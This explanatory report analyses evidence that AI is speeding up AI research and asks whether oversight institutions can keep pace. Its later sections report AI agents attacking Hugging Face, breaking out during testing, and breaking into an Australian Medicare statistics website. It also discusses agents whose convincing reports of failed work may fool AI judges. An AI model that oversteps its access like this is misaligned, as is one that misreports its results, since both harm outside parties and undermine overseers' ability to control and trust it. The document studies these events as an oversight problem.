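The chip technology loop may be quicker than its delays suggest, because new chips provide most of the computing power in use. When total computing power grows 2.5-fold in a year, chips added that year provide 60% of it (1 − 1/2.5). A better design could therefore account for most of the world's AI computing power about a year after factories switched to it. With growth of only 20% a year, new chips would provide 17%.

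AlphaEvolve already helps design Google's AI chips, which is a weak version of this loop. Forethought expects full automation of chip research to come later than full automation of AI research. The work is more varied, and much of the knowledge passes between specialists inside chip companies, where AI developers can't easily collect it as training data. Many experiments also need physical equipment, so an agent can't check its ideas as quickly as it can time a software kernel. The easiest gains should come from new designs that existing factories can produce without refitting.

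The timing is very uncertain, but 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests five to twenty years for the loops beyond algorithms. Forethought describes a "bumpy" path on which software rapidly improves about a thousandfold, then progress slows until more and better chips arrive. Observers might reasonably mistake this slowdown for a permanent one.

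### Automating software and hardware research together

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these loops in a single model of the economy to find when growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Research in one field helps the others, as when better chips let software researchers test more ideas. Higher output also pays for more research and more computing power. Growth becomes explosive when these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

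To apply the condition, one needs the share of income that goes to workers, the strength of diminishing returns in each research field, and the share of tasks that AI systems do in each sector. In a summary of the work, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, give these results:

- If AI systems automate the same share of tasks everywhere, growth becomes explosive at 13%.
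- At 8%, steady growth is already twice as fast.
- Automating a task in hardware research brings the economy about ten times as far towards the threshold as automating a task in ordinary production, because diminishing returns have been so much weaker in hardware.

In one simulation, AI systems do all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and output grows to infinity within six years. The model must break down before then, as with the growth equation for software, but a little automation outside software still makes a large difference.

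The 13% threshold is surprisingly low, and it depends on the economists' assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, which means that more work on the automated tasks can always make up for too little work on the rest. Suppose output depended only on labour, and AI systems did 1,000 times as much work on 13% of the tasks while people did the rest as before. With an elasticity of 1, output would rise by a factor of 1,000^0.13, or about 2.5, and a millionfold increase in the AI systems' work would raise it about sixfold. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same weights, output could never rise by more than 15%, however much work the AI systems did.

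Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but answer that AI systems may keep taking over new tasks. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, output can grow at most by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the automated share of tasks. That is twofold when AI systems do half of the tasks, tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. Growth can therefore continue as long as the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking fast enough. Whether it would is an empirical question that cannot be answered from the model.

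Even past the threshold, output could take many decades to explode if it is only just above it. The six-year figure leaves out bottlenecks between tasks, and Davidson and colleagues say physical limits on building computing power could also slow growth. By Wei's timetable, six years is enough for one round of new fabs, or two at most, so an explosion that fast would need much quicker construction or large gains from existing factories.

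### Designs that wait for a laboratory

Outside computing, an AI system can often produce a design in minutes that takes months to test. Suppose it designs proteins to bind to a target molecule, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of binding. A laboratory that tests 29 of them has a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁹). Doubling the success rate to one in five would cut the number needed for the same chance to 14, but a batch of 14 takes about as long to test as a batch of 29. Better designs save much time only when they make a whole round of testing unnecessary. Binding is also only an early requirement, since a medicine must be safe, reach the right tissue and have a useful effect there.

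Clinical trials take longer still, because researchers may have to wait for enough participants to fall ill and for the drug to take effect. Suppose a trial needs 300 cases to show whether a drug prevents a disease, and 1% of participants fall ill each year. With 10,000 participants the trial takes three years, and with 30,000 it takes one. More money, or software that finds suitable participants faster, could shorten the first wait. But if the drug needs two years to have any effect, even a trial with a million participants would take at least two years.

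A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening was limited by both the time needed to see outcomes and the number of participants. Early results showed that AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. To find out whether it also reduced the number of missed cancers, the researchers had to wait and count the cancers that doctors diagnosed before the women's next screening. Reading the scans faster could not shorten that wait. In *The Lancet* in January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported 12% fewer such cancers with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant, so even about 106,000 women were too few to settle the question.

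Chan and colleagues note that the same delays affect how AI systems learn. Feedback may be slower, noisier and more expensive in biology than in coding, so AI systems could become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before they are as good at developing medicines.

### Robots and automated laboratories

Laboratories spend a lot of time waiting for people, and robots could remove much of that wait. A laboratory that runs day and night operates 168 hours a week instead of 40, so it can do about four times as many short experiments with the same equipment. An agent can read each result as it arrives and have the next experiment ready immediately. But a cell culture that takes a week to grow will still take a week in an automated laboratory.

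Running a laboratory or a chip factory unattended would take very reliable robots. If a robot gets each step right 95% of the time and can't repair a failure, it completes a twenty-step procedure only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 98% of the time. Robots that notice and correct their own mistakes could manage with lower reliability per step, and a laboratory can also simplify the job by using fixed machines for its most repeated steps. Forethought still expects physical work in chip production to be automated last, partly because robotics has progressed more slowly than other areas of AI.

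AI systems might also find ways to avoid some of the waiting. Accurate simulations could rule out bad designs before anyone makes them. In medicine, a blood test that reliably predicts whether patients will be well in five years could let researchers finish a trial within months. Researchers would first have to follow some patients for the full five years to establish that the test is reliable, but every later trial of a similar drug could then use it. Much of the benefit of faster research may come from starting long waits earlier and going through them once instead of every time.

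### Software research in the meantime

An AI company can train its next model without waiting for these trials and experiments to finish. An agent that tests a new optimiser needs chips and electricity now, but not a new medicine or a better robot. Slow physical work slows software research mainly by limiting the supply of computing power.

Delays in building chip factories might not slow the loop in time. In Chan and colleagues' accelerating case, software becomes 512 times as good in about 17 months, and a fab that TSMC started on the first day would probably still be under construction at the end. The supply of chips would also grow during those months, because factories and data centres that companies began years earlier would keep opening. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the computing power of newly sold chips would be about 3.7 times as large after 17 months. If software research needs ever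 more experiments, this growth would support faster progress than in models with a fixed supply of chips, but factories could not increase production fast enough to match a sudden rise in the number of agents.

Other technology could change much less than the AI models do. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI systems that surpass people at everything might not speed up technological progress very much, because it takes time to run experiments, set up supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulations. Defences that rely on physical work, such as vaccines, would face the same delays. A government that judged the pace of AI by the number of new drugs and factories could therefore miss a hundredfold improvement, within a year, in the software in a few data centres.

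## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

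The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they have risen since.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
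| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one year, 1.9 times its old pace. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The confidence interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for choices such as which models to include, and some of those choices almost eliminate the acceleration. METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is only 1.4 when it includes all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of its rise was catching up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own trend might be the better guide.

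METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current increase in Anthropic's pace of progress, perhaps about 80%. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and without AI the pace would be 1.2.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid revealing information that could help other developers. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore cannot recalculate the 80% figure, which is the judgment of well-informed people.

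### Other explanations for the faster trend

The answer depends heavily on a few recent models, some of them unreleased. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once METR included more of Anthropic's internal models. The public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same trend before and after it.

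A jump alone is hard to reconcile with the internal models, but a smaller jump could still be part of the explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with different trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fit the data quite well. A jump might come from one unusually large model, whereas a steeper trend means progress has sped up.

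Soon after the jump, Todd considered four explanations for it in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* It might have been a fluke, especially as Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and may just have caught up. Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusual amount, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was much larger. Models might have become better at working as agents, or AI might have sped up the research. METR later ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but says factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

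Progress has sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The agents of 2024 could do little research, so a new training method is a more likely cause. A near-doubling in 2026 therefore doesn't by itself show that the feedback loop has become stronger.

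Epoch AI found the earlier acceleration in only three of four measures of capability. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks in which models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Reinforcement learning had not focused on that kind of work. Similarly, a doubled pace on well-specified tasks might not extend to the open-ended research that agents did badly in the shadow evaluations.

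### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. The argument has three steps.

**Algorithms are only part of progress.** Capability depends on algorithms and on training compute, and AI research speeds up only the algorithms. If algorithms normally provide a share *s* of progress, doubling the overall pace requires

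speed-up in algorithms = (1 + *s*) / *s*

This is 2.5 if algorithms account for two-thirds of progress, and 3 if they account for half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it.

**Algorithmic research requires compute for experiments as well as labour.** If the two matter equally and compute keeps growing as it did before, the speed-up in algorithmic progress is the square root of the uplift to labour. A speed-up of 2 to 3 times would therefore require an uplift of 4 to 9 times.

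Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that it may need to be around 10 after several months, though substantially more or less is plausible.

An uplift of 10 means the same staff work ten times as fast, not that there are ten times as many of them. Anthropic staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12 from internal models, which Cotra notes is surprisingly close.

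The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculated uplift depends heavily on the exponent chosen for labour. For a speed-up of 2.5, Redwood Research's main exponent gives the uplift of 5.3 mentioned earlier, but its alternative exponents give very different results: 3.7 with an exponent of 0.7, and 21 with an exponent of 0.3.

The third step could also matter much more than the rise from 9 to 10 suggests. Suppose software used to triple in quality each year and now improves 2.5 times as fast. After six months, it is 2.3 times as good as it would have been at the old pace. If each doubling in quality makes further progress twice as hard (a *β* of 1 in the growth equation), keeping up the faster pace then takes 2.5 × 2.3, or 5.7, times as much effective research effort as there would have been without AI. If labour and compute are equally important, that requires a labour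 uplift of about 32.

Even the enthusiastic reports from staff are far below 32. Either ideas are getting harder to find more slowly than this, or the faster pace has not lasted that long, or Anthropic has also had more compute for experiments than it would have had under the old trend.

### How much of the credit belongs to compute

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes the case for extra experiment compute. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, a company has a strong reason to buy or reassign chips for those tests. Suppose AI makes labour *K* times as productive and the company increases R&D compute by the same factor. In Redwood Research's formula,

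speed of progress = *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*

Labour then accounts for 55% of their combined contribution and compute for 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in those proportions attributes 44% to AI's direct help and 36% to compute, with the other 20% due to neither.

Comments from METR's interviews support this. One Anthropic researcher described being able to "spam 10 ideas" and see what worked, and another said that ideas and compute were now the only bottlenecks. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli points out that growth in experiment compute could still be the cause. METR also expected no serious shortage of experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli thinks this is because Anthropic can keep adding more.

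The weak point, which Tadepalli acknowledges, is the assumption that each additional chip costs the same. To get more chips for research, a company has to buy them in a tight market or divert them from serving customers. If chips get more expensive as the company uses more of them, it adds fewer, and AI's share of the credit is larger. But for that share to reach 80%, the cost of the next unit of compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold each time the company doubled its compute. If labour and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even if the cost rises fourfold with each doubling.

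Anthropic might also have been too slow to reallocate its chips. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, because allocating compute is one of a frontier company's main concerns. For AI to deserve 80% of the credit, Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the ideal reallocation after a year.

Public spending figures only partly help in judging whether compute explains faster progress. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, uses Epoch AI's data to trace the company's compute spending back to $433 million in 2023. Much of the growth since then came before October 2025 and already contributed to the earlier pace of progress. R&D compute could explain a faster pace only if it grew faster than before. Total spending can't show whether it did, because it also covers the chips that serve customers.

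The two sides are also partly answering different questions. If Anthropic added experiment chips because its agents could make good use of them, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra chips. In that sense AI caused the full 80%. But Anthropic still had to pay for the chips or reassign them from other work, so this part of the acceleration is not self-sustaining and could stop when the company runs out of money or chips to reassign.

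Tadepalli's account would also greatly reduce Cotra's estimate. If compute rises in step with labour, a 2.5-fold speed-up in algorithmic progress requires only a 2.5-fold uplift, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, instead of a 5- or 6-fold one. Anthropic could then be progressing twice as fast even though its staff overestimate their productivity several-fold.

### OpenAI's counts of agent work

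According to OpenAI's own data, reported by Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

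*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the 3.1 figure measures how long agents run, in units of eight hours. The figure does not measure discoveries or successful experiments. An agent might write in an hour what would take a person a day, or run all night on an idea that fails, so we can't convert running time into uplift. OpenAI says the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with these figures, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

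In November, OpenAI added estimates of how often agents succeed without help at the research tasks they are given. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

A doubling in seven months is fast, but a 46% success rate is still far too low for unattended research. If a project needs five such tasks in a row and each succeeds independently, agents would finish only 2% of projects without help (0.46⁵). Even at 79% per task, they would finish 31%. People who step in between tasks can save many of the remaining projects, which is one reason agents can be very useful to researchers long before they can replace them.

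The change in the success rate since March also depends on which tasks researchers give to agents. They now give agents more complex work, so the rate may understate how much the agents have improved. But researchers also learn what their agents are good at, and could raise the rate by keeping other tasks for themselves. Repeating a fixed set of tasks with each new model would separate improvement in the agents from changes in the choice of tasks.

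Spending has risen as well. By the November report, the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. The heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*). If the August and November figures count costs in the same way, the median roughly quadrupled within a few months. This is good evidence that researchers want the agents, but research output does not necessarily rise in proportion to spending.

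AI judges add another source of error to all such success rates. No company could have people grade every agent session, but an AI judge that reads the record may accept a confident report of work that failed. If the judge is equally lenient every month, the measured success rate will be too high, but a rise in it will still be real. The greater danger is that newer models may write more convincing reports, leading the judge to accept more failures. Suppose agents really succeeded at 23% of tasks in both March and October, and the judge made no mistakes in March. If it accepted 30% of the failures in October, the measured rate would rise from 23% to 46%. Regularly comparing the judge's verdicts with people's, on sessions from each new model, would reveal this drift.

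### OpenAI's pretraining record

Measuring pretraining loss requires no judges, because a computer can calculate exactly how well a model predicts a piece of text. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen code from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data, which show loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then.

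In terms of perplexity, the yearly fall went from about 2% to about 14%. Nine months at the new pace lower the loss as much as five years at the old one. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead, because each further reduction in loss normally takes a larger increase in compute than the last.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation for the timing, arguing that OpenAI had failed for about two years to scale up pretraining. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming together at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used a stock of computing power it had not been able to exploit before. Loss would then fall very quickly for a while, even if AI had not sped up the research.

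gw presents this as the default explanation that others have to beat, not as established fact. It predicts that the fall in loss will slow down once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AI is the main cause, loss should keep falling quickly through several more models. The public record cannot yet distinguish the two, because it covers less than a year since the break.

The public ECI shows no similar break, which is also puzzling. On 5 December, METR researchers suggested that this is because models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens as they work on a problem (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Loss doesn't capture this benefit, while benchmarks usually let the finished model reason at length before it answers. A model could therefore improve greatly on one measure and less on the other. METR presents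 this as a hypothesis that has had less review than its main research.

Another limitation is that a company could lower its loss on the test text by training on more code, or on code more like its own, without improving its models as much at other things. To find out whether AI caused the fall in loss, outsiders would also need to know how much compute each model used and which improvements came from agents.

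### Lines of code

Anthropic's best-known figure is that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before agents. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the true gain.

Kwa's simplest model gives equal weight to code and to the rest of a researcher's work, such as thinking, writing and planning:

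research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises √8 times, or about 2.8 times. Under Redwood Research's formula, that would speed up algorithmic research by about 1.8 times if experiment compute stayed fixed.

The uplift stays close to 2.8 whether code and other work are easy or hard to substitute for each other. If they are strong complements, extra code alone helps little, so researchers would spend less time coding. Total code could then rise eightfold only if agents made each hour of coding vastly more productive, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute for other work, researchers spend more time on it, and a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough to explain the eightfold rise. The larger speed-up in the first case nearly offsets the smaller benefit of extra code, so the uplift is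 similar in both.

But the model assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial with software developers, completed changes contained between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when developers could use AI. If we adjust for this using a middle value of 1.83, an eightfold rise in lines becomes a 4.4-fold rise, for an uplift of about 2.1. If half of the remaining code is also barely useful, such as charts or tools that nobody would have written by hand, the uplift falls to about 1.5.

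Kwa still thinks coding agents alone have probably made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, but others at METR disagree. Anthropic could narrow the range by sampling old and new code and measuring how much of each it could delete without losing anything useful.

### Surveys and a trial

Asking researchers how much AI speeds up their work is easier, but their answers depend on how they interpret the question. A fourfold uplift should mean that AI helps staff as much as being able to do four hours of work in every hour, with meetings and thinking sped up as well as typing. Redwood Research proposed that definition and considered a fourfold uplift at Anthropic very unlikely. An engineer who has just seen an agent write a day's code in an hour may be thinking only of the speedup in coding.

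Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also used a staff survey as evidence about risk. METR (2026) reviewed the survey and found that it provided little evidence. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, posed very little risk of automating R&D, but based this on other evidence.

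METR had good reason to distrust self-reports. In its 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and outside experts predicted a cut of 38–39%. The developers took 19% longer with AI, as 3Blue1Brown recounts in a profile of METR. Afterwards, they still thought AI had sped them up by about 20%.

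We can infer little from the slowdown about research in late 2026, because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker. METR's February progress report includes newer data on how AI accelerates developers (METR, 2026). The developers' mistake is more relevant today than the slowdown, since there is no sign that people have become better at judging how long a task would have taken without AI.

Participants in the trial expected to need 76% of the usual time but needed 119%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.6. An error that large would reduce a reported fourfold uplift to about 2.6 and a reported twelvefold one to about 7.7. Staff could be making larger errors now, because as agents do more of the work, people less often do comparable tasks by hand. But if there were no speed-up at all, staff would have to be making much larger errors than the trial participants did to report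 these uplifts.

Counts of public discoveries could provide evidence that doesn't depend on people's impressions. In an August 2026 note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush tracked the rate of discoveries by people and AI systems in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised it. These counts leave out what frontier companies keep private, including most of their training methods. They are also easier to raise than the pace of AI research, because a thousand agents can look for software flaws or proofs at the same time, whereas a new training method still needs chips and a training run.

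### What the forecasts assume

Forecasters have extended these trends into the next two years. Cotra gives one of the shortest forecasts, writing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on who does its AI R&D and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do almost all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In February 2026, before most of this evidence appeared, Kwa published a simple model that predicted 99% automation of AI R&D in around 2032.

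These are all extrapolations or goals, and they rest on different assumptions. Todd assumes that agents will take over the remaining work as quickly as they took over the first part. But agents took over coding and monitoring first because those tasks have quick, clear results. The remaining work includes choosing research directions, which agents have done much worse at.

Forecasts based on one capability score also assume that scores on one test will carry over to another. For example, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* starts from Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of roughly twelve hours and converts Mythos Preview's higher ECI score into 2.86 further doublings, which gives a horizon of 87 hours (12 × 2^2.86), or more than two working weeks. The conversion worked for older models, but it is most likely to fail when a jump is unusually large, as this one is. An error of one doubling in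 either direction would change the answer to 43 or 174 hours.

Cotra's extrapolation needs the loop to compound. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that this requires about 15% more research effort for each point on the ECI. A crude comparison using the staff reports suggests a smaller increase. Anthropic's researchers reported an uplift of about 4 with Mythos Preview in March 2026 and about 12 with internal models by the autumn. METR's new trend is about 29 AECI points a year, so the models would have gained roughly 17 points in those seven months. A threefold rise in uplift over 17 points is about 7% per point.

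By that calculation, the acceleration would not sustain itself, even with a twelvefold uplift. But the faster estimate of software progress lowers the requirement to about 7%, which puts the loop right at the threshold. The calculation treats AECI points like ECI points and depends on two informal self-reports, so it can't establish whether the acceleration will sustain itself. It does show that a large uplift today is compatible with either outcome, and that the forecast depends on how much the next point of capability adds.

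Recent forecasts have also underestimated the speedup. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, but by September Anthropic's own estimate was at least 1.5. According to Lorica, OpenAI's Pachocki thinks a burst of new training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

The next few models should help distinguish between these explanations. If AI is the main cause and the loop compounds, Anthropic's AECI trend should steepen again in 2027, and OpenAI's loss should keep falling quickly after it finishes its backlog of pretraining work. If extra experiment compute caused much of the speedup, progress should slow when the company can no longer add chips at the same rate. If larger models produced a one-off jump, capability would stay higher, but progress would slow to something closer to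 its old pace.

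## Where would institutions fall behind?

If Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, they improve about twice as much during any fixed delay in overseeing them. They would improve about as much during a three-month review as they did during a six-month review under the old trend.

Suppose that in January 2027 a company finishes training a model that can complete a month-long research project unsupervised, and starts using it for the company's own AI research. Safety staff, outside evaluators, regulators, legislators and diplomats would each have to notice the change, decide what to do and act. Events in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how long that would take.

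### The company's own safety staff

Safety staff can act within days once they know about a problem. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had attacked its systems. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own models were responsible. It said so publicly the next day. OpenAI (2026) reported that by 28 July it had deactivated and encrypted an unreleased model involved in the attack. It had also tightened controls on its research systems, which slowed research somewhat.

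That response was quick, but Hugging Face had stopped the attack before OpenAI made the connection. The unreleased model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell, so a safety review tied to product launches would not have covered it.

Other problems go unnoticed for much longer. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap in these safeguards that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic released at least four versions of Claude Opus during those eleven months, and disclosed the gap in August 2026. A missing filter is fairly simple to check for, but a new ability is harder to find because someone has to think of testing for it.

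In the January example, the staff would probably notice the new ability quickly, since their colleagues would be using it every day. Deciding what to do about it would be harder, because the same model would be speeding up everyone's work.

### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators start later and depend on the company for access. Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, and METR published its review of the report's section on automated research on 8 May. The review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. By then, Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 and given some outside users Mythos Preview. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, appeared in May, about two months after the period it assessed.

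The next round took longer. Anthropic's August report described its models as of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November, almost four months after that date. It agreed that the July models had posed little catastrophic risk, but METR thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If they had, the delay left much less time to prepare.

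The public report was also more confident than the version METR saw, as Brinsa (2026) shows in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it thought a true figure above 2 was plausible. The public statement was consistent with this estimate but left out how close it was to 2 and how uncertain the company was.

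METR had unusually good access for its assessment of the acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published its assessment a week later. But Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know evidence is missing but can't weigh it.

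Anthropic's caution is understandable, since a detailed account of how it speeds up research would help competitors do the same. But this means companies have the most reason to withhold the evidence that would best show an acceleration.

Terms of access vary too. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers expected different terms in future. An evaluator that works by invitation still can't begin until the company invites it.

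### What regulators can see

When a company releases a model, users, researchers, journalists and competitors start finding out what it can do, and regulators can learn from all of them. Regulators don't get this information about a model that stays inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how laws and proposals from 2025 deal with such models. It compares AI with nuclear power, where US government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

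California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both partly cover developers' internal use of their own models. According to Kwon and Casper, the laws require large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from this use and to send regulators a confidential summary of those assessments every quarter.

Several gaps remain:

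- Companies must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. It could refer to the number of users, the number of hours or how much the company relies on the results.
- The company decides which changes to a model are large enough to require a new disclosure. A model assessed in January could change a little every day and be much more capable by March, without any single change crossing the company's own threshold.
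- Regulators receive summaries without the underlying test data, and neither law gives them an independent way to check the summaries.
- The public reports on new models are due only when a company makes a model available to others.

The European Union's AI Act probably covers internal use as well, because it applies to systems that a company puts into service for itself. Its code of practice calls for a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, which suits a fast-changing system better than a fixed date would. But the company again decides which changes are material, and detailed reports are due only when the model goes on the market. For a purely internal model, European regulators mostly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures.

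If the company in the example began using its model in early January, California might not hear about it until the end of March. When a gain comes at a random point in a quarter, an average of six weeks pass before the quarter ends, and the company then needs time to write the summary. The company might also discuss the risk of catastrophe in the summary without mentioning that research had sped up.

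Both states also set much shorter deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours, and both require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a new ability is not an incident, so a model could double the pace of a company's research without triggering any of these deadlines.

### The Medicare breach, day by day

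Even for a clear incident, a reporting deadline can only start once the company knows what has happened. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of a public model broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

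| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the website | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency responsible for the website | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the website is vulnerable | 88 |
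| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have learned of the breach | 92 |

Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported the government's public announcement on 24 September, 97 days after the breach.

Of the 92 days before senior officials knew, 83 passed before OpenAI told the government. A 15-day deadline starting on 12 August would have brought OpenAI's email forward by two weeks, and a 72-hour deadline by almost four. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days. OpenAI found the breach only when it looked back through billions of agent runs. (Whether the breach would count as a critical safety incident under either state's law is a separate question.)

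The government also lost time. OpenAI's email sat unread for about a day and a half in an inbox meant for tips from the public, and a weekend passed before staff began to check it. Those delays are easier to fix, for example by giving AI companies a direct line to someone on duty. But even with a perfect system for handling warnings, the government would have learned nothing for almost twelve weeks.

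### Legislatures and international bodies

Legislators can introduce a bill quickly. Two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill to require shutdown controls for powerful models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft was dated 13 July, before Hugging Face had disclosed anything. The incident therefore drew attention to an existing proposal but did little to shape it. The bill's reporting rules even exclude events during structured testing, which OpenAI's models were undergoing when they broke out.

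Putting a law into force takes longer, and the time varies widely. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect about three months later. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, but it takes effect more than a year later. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The governor signed it in July 2026, but the audits don't begin until 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). After the Medicare breach, the Australian government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

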